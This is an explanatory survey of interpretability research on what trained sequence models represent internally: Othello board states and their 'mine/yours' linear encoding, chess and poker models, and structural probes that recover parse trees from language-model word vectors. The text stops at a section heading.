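# Board positions and grammatical structure found inside trained neural networks

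## What it means to find structure inside a network

Neural networks trained only to predict the next item of a sequence often come to contain information that is not explicit in the sequence. In the best-known case, a network receives a list of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C5", and learns to predict the next one. Nobody gives it the rules or shows it a board. Yet researchers can tell from the numbers inside the trained network, for nearly every square, whether a disc lies there and whose it is. Similarly, the numbers inside networks trained to predict the next word of a text contain information about the grammar of a sentence, which a plain string of words does not mark.

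People disagree about whether a network trained to predict data holds only surface statistics, a long list of correlations that happen to predict well, or a representation of the process that produced the data.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built their Othello experiments around the question of whether a network learns only correlations or something more like a model. The first view is simpler. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe it as treating a language model as an enormous table of word counts, which records how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a", and so on for a vast number of other strings. They reply that the training task determines what the network should output but not how it produces that output. They also think the choice is less stark than it looks,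 since one network can use both crude correlations and something more like a model. If they are right, it makes more sense to ask which mechanism the network uses for a given task than to look for one verdict on the whole network.

The second view is often called "world model", a term with several senses, some stronger than others. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses the weak sense, in which a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data.

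### Predicting the next token

The items of a sequence are its tokens: a move in a game record, a word or piece of a word in a text. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then nudges the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) so that this token would have received a higher probability. Formally, training minimises the average of

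−log p(next token | all tokens before it)

over the whole data set. That is the entire training signal. In Othello-GPT, the network that Li and colleagues trained, the vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square of the board except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start.

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the architecture behind most present-day language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers (512 of them in Othello-GPT). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts:

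- Attention moves information between positions. For each position it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, and mixes information from them in those proportions. Several such units, called attention heads, work in parallel within a layer.
- The feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately and applies a nonlinear transformation to its vector.

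Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. If h is the vector at one position, a layer does this (leaving out some rescaling steps):

h′ = h + Attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts it into probabilities for the next token. Activations are all the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. Because the weights stay the same from one input to the next while the activations change with every move, the activations are the place to look for any record of the current game.

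### Othello, and why its board is hard to recover

Two players share an 8×8 board, with columns A to H from left to right and rows 1 to 8 from top to bottom. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with black discs on D5 and E4 and white discs on D4 and E5, and Black moves first.

To move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that it outflanks at least one opposing disc. The new disc outflanks opposing discs when they form an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between it and another disc of the player's colour. The player then flips every outflanked disc, in all directions. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* restrict flips to discs in direct line with the one just placed, so flips do not set off further flips. A player must move if they have a legal move, and otherwise passes.

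The three moves from the opening example go as follows.

| Move | Outflanking line | Disc flipped | Black then holds | White then holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | D5, E4 | D4, E5 |
| Black F5 | F5–E5–D5 | E5 | D5, E4, E5, F5 | D4 |
| White D6 | D6–D5–D4 | D5 | E4, E5, F5 | D4, D5, D6 |
| Black C5 | C5–D5–E5 | D5 | C5, D5, E4, E5, F5 | D4, D6 |

D5 goes from black to white and back to black, although the list "F5 D6 C5" never mentions it. White can now play B4, B6, F4 or F6. (Li and colleagues use a mirror image of the standard board, with C5, D6, E3 and F4 as the possible opening moves, so square names in their figures do not match ordinary notation.)

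The colour of a square in Othello depends on the order of the moves as well as on who played where, so working out the colours requires replaying the game in order, including the flips. In the games F5 D6 C3 F4 and F5 F4 C3 D6, Black plays F5 and C3 and White plays D6 and F4, but White's two moves come in the opposite order. The first game ends with a white disc on D5 and a black one on E4, while the second ends with those colours swapped. In the first game, White's move to D6 flips D5 because White still holds D4 at the far end of the line. In the second, Black has captured D4 by the time White plays D6, so D5 stays black.

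*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how much the flips matter by training a classifier on facts such as who had placed a disc on each square and how many moves ago, without computing any flips. In random games, the classifier labelled about 80% of all squares correctly but only 64% of the occupied ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between black and white. Even who placed a disc can depend on earlier board positions, because the move lists that Othello-GPT receives do not mark passes.

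Chawla and colleagues define a game by a starting board B₀, a rule V that lists the legal moves on any board, and a rule U that gives the new board after a move. After the k-th move m, the board is Bₖ = U(mₖ, Bₖ₋₁), and the legal next moves are V(Bₖ). The network's input contains the moves m₁ to mₖ, and its training target is a single next move drawn from V(Bₖ). The board Bₖ appears in neither. The network could predict the next move by keeping something like Bₖ and updating it. Or it could rely on many local rules of the form "if C5 has just followed D6, treat D5 as black", each of them right in some games and wrong in others, but together right nearly always. Good predictions alone don't show which method the network uses.

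### Probes, interventions and other tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a trained network. To probe for square D5, they run the network on many games, store the residual stream after each move, and label each stored vector with the true content of D5, which an ordinary Othello program can supply. The probe learns to predict the label from the vector, and the researchers then test it on vectors it did not train on.

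The simplest kind of probe is linear. It computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer (say black, white or empty for a board square) and picks the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe passes the activations through a small network of its own. This makes it more powerful but harder to interpret, since the probe might be doing part of the computation attributed to the network being studied.

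Even a perfect probe shows only that the information can be extracted from the network. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare probing to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

Interventions go after this gap. The researcher changes the activations in the middle of a run and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In the position after F5 D6 C5, suppose the researcher alters the residual stream so that the probe reads E5 as white instead of black. On a real board with that one disc turned over, F6 would stop being legal for White, B5, E3 and G5 would become legal, and B4, B6 and F4 would stay as they were. If the network's predictions shift in just this way, then whatever the researcher changed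 has a hold on the choice of move, and the pond comparison no longer fits. If nothing happens, the probe may have been reading a by-product. (Or the edit was too weak, or later layers repaired it, so a null result takes some care.)

Single neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because each fires for unrelated inputs (*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026). A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites the original network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning. A circuit is a set of identified components, such as attention heads and MLP neurons, that together carry out a particular computation.

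### Hidden structure in sentences

For text, the counterpart of the board is the grammatical structure of the sentence, and two ways of describing it recur in this literature.

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, called its head. One word, usually the main verb, has no head and forms the root. Jurafsky and Martin (2021), in *Speech and Language Processing*, parse the sentence "I prefer the morning flight through Denver" like this:

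```
prefer
├── I
└── flight
    ├── the
    ├── morning
    └── Denver
        └── through
```

"I" is the subject of "prefer" and "flight" is its object. The other words attach to "flight", either directly or via "Denver". The distance between two words, counted in links, can differ a lot from their distance in the sentence. "Prefer" and "Denver" are five places apart in the sentence but only two links apart in the tree. These link counts are a definite target for a probe to predict.

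A context-free grammar describes structure from the top down, with rules that rewrite a single symbol into a string of symbols. Here is a toy one, where a vertical bar separates alternatives:

```
S  → NP V
NP → the N | the N that NP V
N  → dog | cat | rat
V  → ran | saw | heard
```

The rules first rewrite S (a sentence) as "NP V". The second option for NP turns this into "the N that NP V V", and applying the first option to the remaining NP gives "the N that the N V V". Replacing each N and V with a word produces "the dog that the cat saw ran". The capital-letter symbols, called nonterminals, never appear in the finished sentence, but they determine which words may follow which.

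As in Othello, the recent past is not enough to predict what comes next. "The cat saw" is a complete sentence in this grammar, but "the dog that the cat saw" ends with the same three words and needs another verb. Each further clause adds one more verb that must come before the sentence can end, so no predictor that looks back a fixed number of words gets every case right. A predictor has to keep some running record, but the record need not be a tree. For this grammar, the last word and a count of the nouns that still need a verb would be enough. A network that had learned the counter would make the same predictions as one that had learned the tree.

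### From toy grammars to chess

Researchers were looking for grammar inside next-word predictors before the transformer existed. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network, which takes in one word at a time together with its own previous internal state, on two- and three-word sentences from a tiny artificial grammar. When Elman grouped the words by the internal states they produced, nouns separated from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. A 1991 follow-up used sentences with relative clauses, where a verb must agree with a noun several words back, and found that the internal states reflected whether that noun was singular or plural. In the 2010s networks became far too large to inspect by eye this way, and researchers turned to probes. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2016 to fit a linear classifier to each layer of a network. Within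 a few years other groups had fitted probes for parts of speech, tense and the depth of the parse tree, among other things. Such claims are hard to test on natural language, however, because linguists disagree about the right tree for many sentences.

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on chess games, where the hidden state is known exactly. The games were written in a notation that gives each move as a starting square and an ending square, as in "e2e4", so a prompt alone can test whether the model tracks the board. For example, given the game "e2e4 e7e5" followed by "f1", the model has to supply the square to which the piece on f1 moves. The legal answers are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6, because f1 holds a bishop and the pawn that blocked it has moved away. The model's predicted ending square was legal 97.7% of the time.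 Accuracy dropped when the model could not attend to the full history of the game.

That is good evidence that the model tracks the pieces somehow. But a test through the output reaches only as much of the board as the prompted move depends on, and it leaves open what form the information takes inside. Li and colleagues took up the problem at this point, with the simpler game of Othello, and looked at the activations themselves. Researchers have since approached the question in five ways:

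- They read structure out of activations with probes, for boards and for sentences.
- They edit the structure that a probe has found and watch whether the predictions follow.
- They trace which components compute the structure, and how. A board that the network keeps up to date and a heap of local rules ought to look quite different at this level.
- They train networks on artificial grammars of their own making, so that the correct tree for every string is available for comparison.
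- They test behaviour on new tasks, where correlations picked up from the training data may no longer help.

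## Reading board positions from game-playing models

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT separately on two collections of games. The larger had 20 million games in which a program chose every move at random from the legal ones. The smaller had about 140,000 championship games between human players, a fifth of which they kept for testing. Both versions of the network had 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and both started from random weights. The network receives each move as an arbitrary label. A4 is word 4 of the vocabulary and H6 is word 58, and nothing in the input marks A4 as a neighbour of B4. Anything the network encodes about the board's geometry must therefore come from the order of moves in the games.

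The first check is whether the network follows the rules. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% of the time after training on championship games, compared with 93.29% before any training. The championship network had far fewer games to learn from, but the type of game probably matters too. In a random game every legal move is equally likely, so the best prediction spreads its probability evenly over all of them. Human players avoid most legal moves because they are bad, so a network can predict human games quite well without distinguishing bad moves from illegal ones.

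The 0.01% figure makes the network look slightly better than it is, because it counts only the single most likely move. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) added up the probability that the network trained on random games gives to all illegal moves. The total grows during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised its games by rebuilding the 20-million-game training set without any game that opens with C5. Othello has four possible opening moves, so this removes a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was still only 0.02%, which memorising whole games can't explain. The network could still be using local rules, because a rule about a few neighbouring squares works the same way after any opening.

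### Probing for black, white and empty

To look for the board itself, Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations after each layer. Each probe had to label every square as black, white or empty. They tried two kinds:

- linear: softmax(Wx)
- nonlinear: softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

Here x is the vector of activations, the W's are matrices of learned weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns three scores into three probabilities. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got wrong, by layer and by the network's training data. A probe that always predicted "empty" would get 47% of squares wrong.

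| Layer | Linear, untrained network | Linear, championship games | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, untrained network | Nonlinear, championship games | Nonlinear, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
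| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes do badly. Their error never drops below 20%, and training the network lowers it by only a few points. Their best score, about 80% of squares correct, is no better than what Garg got from a classifier that ignores flips. On the network trained on random games, the nonlinear probes' error falls steadily through the layers to 1.7%, while on an untrained network it stays near 26%. So the nonlinear probe's extra power is not enough by itself to work out the board from an arbitrary scrambling of the moves, and training must have produced something in the network that the probe can use.

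The model's record of the board isn't perfectly up to date. Li and colleagues sorted squares by how long they had been in their current state. Moderately sized probes were less accurate on squares that had changed very recently or had stayed the same for a long time than on those in between. An exact record would produce neither drop in accuracy. Li and colleagues interpret the first drop as a period of uncertainty after a change and the second as forgetting.

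Li and colleagues concluded from the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of probe that the network's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way". This conclusion turned out to depend on how they had labelled the discs.

### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network trained on random games but changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" one move later, even if it has not been flipped.

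With the old labels, a linear probe got at most about 75% of squares right, and a nonlinear probe got 98.7%. With the new labels, a linear probe reached 99.6%. Its accuracy was 90.9% at the earliest point measured in the network and about 99% by the middle. The test set was 1,000 games that the probes had not trained on.

It may seem odd that the choice of words makes such a difference, given that anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other. The trouble is that this translation is a multiplication, and a linear probe can only add. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". Write the disc's actual colour as c, with +1 for black and −1 for white. Then c = m × t:

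| Player to move | t | Disc belongs to | m | c = m × t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | player to move | +1 | +1 | black |
| Black | +1 | opponent | −1 | −1 | white |
| White | −1 | player to move | +1 | −1 | white |
| White | −1 | opponent | −1 | +1 | black |

Suppose the residual stream has one direction for m and another for t, but none for their product. A linear probe for colour then has to find numbers a, b and d such that the sum a·m + b·t + d is positive in the two black rows and negative in the two white ones. The black rows require

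a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0,

and adding these gives 2d > 0. The white rows require

−a + b + d < 0 and a − b + d < 0,

and adding these gives 2d < 0. No value of d satisfies both, so no such probe exists. (This is the exclusive-or problem, a standard example of something a single weighted sum can't compute.)

A nonlinear probe avoids this problem with just two hidden units per square, because ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) equals 2 in both black rows and 0 in both white rows. On this account, the nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues computed only the final multiplication, after the model had already done the harder work of replaying the flips.

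The account also implies that the linear colour probe should be about 76% accurate. About 53% of the squares in these games are empty, so a probe that recognised all of those and guessed the colour of every disc would get 53% plus half of the remaining 47% right. Nanda and colleagues measured 75% and Li and colleagues about 80%, which is close enough to suggest that most of the errors were in colour.

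Relative labels also suit the task. After F5 D6 C5 it is White's turn, and F6 is legal because the diagonal F6–E5–D4 is "empty, yours, mine". That pattern makes F6 legal whoever is to move. With black and white labels, the network would need two patterns, and which one applied would depend on whose turn it was. Othello's rules are the same for both players, so a network that encodes discs relative to the player to move can use one set of weights for both. Nanda and colleagues remark that the encoding looks "perfectly 'sensible'" in hindsight.

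The way they label turns may make the probes somewhat less accurate. They label Black as the player to move at odd steps and White at even ones, but a pass puts this count off by one. They report that the probes get worse near the end of the game, where passes are most common. They suggest other reasons for this, such as the network not needing the full board by then, but mislabelled turns could be part of it.

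More generally, a linear probe can fail because the information is absent, because it is there in a nonlinear form, or because the researcher chose the wrong variable. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the gravitational force between two bodies and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's formula. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder". I think that goes slightly too far for Othello, where a very simple probe is nearly perfect with one labelling but not with the other.

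Later work has confirmed the linear code. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, varied the size of the network and found that the code depends on the network's depth. According to the summary in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a linear code for the board appears even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and it gets stronger as layers are added. Since a single layer has no room to replay the game move by move, this suggests that the network can work out a fair part of the board by some shortcut.

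Cao and colleagues asked whether the activations also reflect the rules. They sorted illegal moves into three kinds: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without outflanking anything, and playing a move that only the opponent could legally make. Linear probes on the activations after layer 5 separated legal moves from illegal ones, and the three kinds from one another. They also tried a method that needs no labels. It measures how far the residual stream shifts from one move to the next and looks for unusual changes around a given move. Given one illegal and one legal move, this method scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Using the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations raised this to about 75%. This signal is still weak, and they leave open whether the network uses any of it.

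### Chess, and the strength of the players

Even the best nonlinear probe of the Othello network trained on championship games got 9.4% of squares wrong, so networks may form clear representations of the board only when the training games are random and nearly unlimited. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship collection was too small, and trained on about 120 times as many games, using 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess.

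Karvonen trained an 8-layer network and a 16-layer network on ordinary written records of chess games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", read one character at a time. This notation is harder to follow than the one Toshniwal and colleagues used, because "Nf3" gives the kind of piece and where it lands but usually not where it came from. The 8-layer network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and scored 46% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which plays at a rating of roughly 1300. The 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64%. In a sample of 100 of the games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

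A chess square can be in 13 states: empty, or holding one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Linear probes identified the state correctly for 99.1% of squares in the 8-layer network and 99.6% in the 16-layer one, against about 75% in untrained networks. Many squares are empty, so a probe could have high overall accuracy but do poorly on the pieces. Karvonen also reports F1 scores for this reason. They combine the share of real cases a probe finds with the share of its positive answers that are right (1 is perfect). The scores were at least 0.97 for every kind of piece in the trained networks, and between about 0.47 and 0.68 in the untrained ones.

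So human games are not an obstacle in themselves. But this doesn't show that too little data held back the championship network, because Karvonen changed both the game and the number of games.

The board position was most readable after layer 6 in the 8-layer network, but the 16-layer network did not match that accuracy until layer 12. The deeper network computed the board over twice as many layers, rather than finishing it just as early and using the extra layers to choose a move. Its board ended up slightly more accurate.

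Karvonen followed Nanda and colleagues in using relative labels, but the chess results can't show whether the network does. Karvonen trained one set of probes on White's moves and another on Black's. Within either set the turn never changes, so "mine" always means the same colour, and the two labellings are equivalent. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports chess probes with absolute colours that are about as accurate as Karvonen's, and in some cases more so. A chess piece keeps its colour for the whole game, which may make absolute colour a more useful thing to encode than it is in Othello. (Some of the probes in that work trained together with the network, though, and this would push the network towards a code that the probe can read.)

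Human games also differ from random ones in that the players vary in strength. Knowing how good the players are helps to predict their next move, but the game record that Karvonen used as input never states it. Karvonen first trained a linear probe to estimate White's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, from activations between turns 25 and 35. It was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for the same probe on an untrained network. Even the untrained network's error was low because most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900. Karvonen then switched to a question that was easier to score, whether the player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. Probes on the trained networks answered correctly 90.5% of the time (16 layers) and 88.6% (8 layers), against about 70% on untrained networks.

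The probe read skill most accurately at the last layer, later than the board. Karvonen suggests that the network estimates skill while it works out the board and the candidate moves, and that this estimate helps it choose among the moves at the end. The probe also classified 99.4% of games that began with 20 random moves as low-skill, which is reasonable because such games resemble those of very weak players.

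All these networks learned only from game records. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) applied 737 linear probes to off-the-shelf versions of Qwen and Mistral, two families of general-purpose language models, as they processed chess games. The probes found information about chess in these models too.

### Do different networks learn the same board?

If the board code reflects the game, networks with different designs should learn similar codes. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama 2. They tested the models on predicting one and two moves ahead. They also looked for mappings from one model's internal representation of the squares to another's. The best mappings matched up to 99% of squares correctly, for models trained on only 20,000 games.

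This is useful because it doesn't depend on a probe trained on labeled board states. But it is evidence about the layout of the board more than about its current state. Two networks could both represent D5 as next to D6 because moves on those squares tend to occur close together in the games, without either representing which player currently holds D5.

Each square has its own probe directions, and when Li and colleagues plotted these, neighbouring squares roughly ended up close together. The pattern is clearer with the relative labels. Beckmann and Queloz projected the directions onto two dimensions and got a recognisable grid, with rows and columns forming approximate lines. But Li and colleagues also saw a jumbled version of the grid in an untrained network, so some of this pattern must come from the games or from the probing method.

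### Separating the square from its owner

A linear probe for Othello has 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and label. The probe does not show how the direction for "D5 is mine" relates to those for "D5 is yours" or "D6 is mine". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether the 192 directions are built from a smaller set of parts.

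Their probe uses an idea that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured information in a network. Give every square s a vector r_s and every label c a vector f_c. To record that a square has a certain label, multiply the two vectors into a table of numbers (their outer product, r_s f_cᵀ). To record a whole board, add up the 64 tables:

B = Σ r_s f_y(s)ᵀ, where y(s) is the label of square s.

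You can look up a square by multiplying B by that square's vector. If the square vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the other 63 squares contribute nothing and the result is exactly that square's label vector. If they aren't quite at right angles, the result includes some interference from the other squares.

The probe first turns the activations h into a table B with a linear map M, then scores each pairing of square and label as r_sᵀ B f_c. M, the square vectors r_s and the label vectors f_c are learned together. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per label, the probe reached the same 99% accuracy as an ordinary linear probe, using 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304.

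The smaller tensor product probe is the better test of whether this saving reflects real structure. With 64 numbers per square, every square can have its own slot, and Lee and colleagues show that the probe is then just the ordinary linear one rewritten. They compared the smaller version with truncated singular value decomposition, a generic compression method that keeps only the most important dimensions of the ordinary probe. With the same number of adjustable values, the generic method reached only 85%, and it needed about one and a half times as many to reach 99%. The comparison somewhat favors the tensor product probe, which was trained at its reduced size, while the generic method cut down a finished probe. Still, splitting the directions into squares and labels seems to capture something that plain compression misses.

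Lee and colleagues also edited the board through their probe. To change D5 from "yours" to "mine", they computed the corresponding change in the table,

ΔB = r_D5 (f_mine − f_yours)ᵀ,

translated it back into a change in the residual stream, and added that at the last position in every layer. Over 1,000 test positions, the network's predictions matched the legal moves of the edited board with close to zero errors on average, even when they changed several squares at once. Edits with ordinary linear probes did about equally well. So the factored directions do affect the network's moves, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer them to the unfactored ones. They also searched over a range of edit strengths for each position, which makes success easier to achieve.

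The square vectors give a cleaner test of the board's geometry than the earlier plots did. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were true neighbours on the board. The row and column gaps between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. To see how much of this came from the games alone, they replaced the network's activations with sums of random vectors that encoded the same boards, and trained the probe again. The gaps then explained 24% of the variation, and only 3% when the boards had randomly coloured squares. So the statistics of real positions account for some of the geometry, and the network adds a good deal more.

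Lee and colleagues show that Othello-GPT's linear directions can be split into tensor products of square and colour parts. They don't claim that the model computes tensor products, or that it has separate components for squares and for colours. They also had to know beforehand to look for squares and owners. Knowing what to look for will be harder in a domain less tidy than Othello.

### Poker, where the state is uncertain

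In Othello and chess the moves determine the position completely. In poker they don't, because the players hold cards that the others can't see. The best a predictor can do is to keep a probability for each possible hidden state, which the literature calls a belief state. If h is the history so far and z a possible hidden state, then

p(next token | h) = Σ p(next token | z, h) · p(z | h), summed over all z.

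The last factor, p(z | h), is the belief. For Othello it puts all its weight on one board.

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) argue from this that linear probes should work in poker too. Suppose an opponent folds 10% of the time with a strong hand and 60% of the time with a weak one. If the probability of a strong hand is p, the probability of a fold is 0.1p + 0.6(1 − p), a weighted sum of the two beliefs. The same holds for any future event if the hidden state captures everything relevant about the past. So if a network stores the whole belief state linearly, a linear probe can recover the probability of any such event.

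They trained a GPT-2-style network on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. In a slight variation on ordinary next-token prediction, they cut some tokens out of each record, moved them to the end, and trained the network to fill them in. They then probed for the rank of a player's hand (a pair, two pairs and so on), which follows from the player's own cards and the shared ones. A linear probe got this right about 80% of the time, and a nonlinear one about 98%. They also probed for equity, the player's chance of winning as estimated by simulation, with the other players' cards hidden. A nonlinear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values, so they accounted for roughly a third of the variation.

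This is much weaker evidence than the board results. A hand's rank depends only on cards that appear in the record, so it is not a belief about anything hidden. Equity also depends on the hidden cards, but a probe could estimate it fairly well from the visible cards alone, since a player with two aces has a good chance of winning against almost anyone. Equity was easiest to decode in the first few layers and harder to decode after that, which fits this reading. The gap between the two probes for hand rank also fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that a linear probe should be enough if the belief state is represented linearly. A better choice of labels might close that gap, as it did for Othello. Kamel and colleagues acknowledge that their data was limited, with too few straights and flushes to probe for, and that simple programs played the hands. A more direct test would probe for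 the probabilities of particular cards in an opponent's hand and check whether they shift correctly with each bet.

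## Reading sentence structure from language models

Each square of an Othello board has its own label, so a board probe can handle the squares one at a time. Grammar consists of links between words, so a probe for it has to work on pairs of words. The correct answers are also less certain than in Othello, because the parse trees come from treebanks, which are collections of sentences that people parsed by hand using one set of conventions.

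### The structural probe

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced a simple way to look for a sentence's whole tree at once. They tested whether the distances between a network's word vectors match the number of links between the words in the tree. These link counts are enough to rebuild the tree, because words one link apart are joined directly.

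Let h_i be the network's vector for word i at some layer. The structural probe is a matrix B, and its estimate of the distance between words i and j is

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

The distance d(i, j) is the squared length of the difference between the two words' vectors after B has transformed it. Training adjusts B to minimize the average of |links(i, j) − d(i, j)| over the pairs of words in each sentence. A single B has to work for every sentence. The probe needs B because the vectors also carry a word's meaning and much else, which B can filter out.

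Take the sentence "The dog near cats barks". In Universal Dependencies (UD), the annotation scheme behind most of the later work, its tree is:

```
barks
└── dog
    ├── The
    └── cats
        └── near
```

In the table below, the numbers above the diagonal are the true link counts. The numbers below the diagonal are invented to show what a fairly good probe might produce.

| | The | dog | near | cats | barks |
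|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | – | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| dog | 1.1 | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| near | 2.6 | 1.9 | – | 1 | 3 |
| cats | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | – | 2 |
| barks | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 | – |

To turn the estimates into a tree, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to link pairs in order of increasing distance, skipping any pair that would close a loop. Here this gives near–cats (0.8), The–dog (1.1), dog–cats (1.3) and dog–barks (1.4), which is the correct tree even though none of the distances is exactly right. If the estimate for cats–barks had been 1.2 instead of 1.6, that link would have been added first, and dog–barks would have been skipped because it would close a loop. Three of the four links would then be correct, for an undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS)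 of 75%.

Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, and there is a geometric reason to expect this. "The", "cats" and "barks" are each one link from "dog" and two links from one another. With plain distances, "The", "dog" and "cats" would have to lie on a straight line with "dog" in the middle. So would "The", "dog" and "barks". That puts "cats" and "barks" at the same point, when they should be two apart. Squared distances avoid the problem if each link gets a direction of its own, at right angles to the others:

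barks = (0, 0, 0, 0)
dog = (1, 0, 0, 0)
The = (1, 1, 0, 0)
cats = (1, 0, 1, 0)
near = (1, 0, 1, 1)

By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance between any two of these points equals the number of links between the words. The squared length of each vector also equals the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to predict depth, which the distance probe doesn't give. Depth shows which way a link points, since the deeper of two linked words depends on the other.

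They tested two networks of the time. ELMo consists of recurrent networks that read the text in both directions. BERT is a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words, using the words on both sides. BERT is therefore not a next-token predictor in the strict sense, and this matters for some of the later comparisons. The sentences came from *Wall Street Journal* articles in the Penn Treebank.

| Vectors that the probe reads | Links correct (UUAS, %) | Correlation with true distances | Root found (%) | Correlation with true depths |
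|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| The same, passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
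| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The untrained layer is an important baseline because it can hold as much information as ELMo's first layer. Without training, it still gets almost 60% of links right, mostly with trees that are close to a simple chain. Training adds another 17 points for ELMo. The tree also takes up a small part of the vectors. ELMo and BERT-large use 1,024 numbers per word, but letting B keep more than 64 or 128 dimensions didn't improve the trees.

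The structural probe is a strict test because one fixed matrix has to put every pair of words at the right distance. Hewitt and Manning point out that a deep network used as a probe would almost certainly parse better. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a parser of the same size, trained to get the final tree right instead of the distances. The parser found more of the correct links in seven of nine languages, but the structural probe did better on the correlation with true distances. So no single number measures how much syntax a network contains, even on one treebank.

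Information about sentence structure would plausibly help a model predict words. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied the original work, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" could be a sentence on their own, but here the chef has run out. The story is much more likely to continue with the chef stocking up and going back to the restaurant than with the chef having to try another store. In the sentence's tree, "chef" is one link from "was", and "store" is four.

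### Direction, type and language

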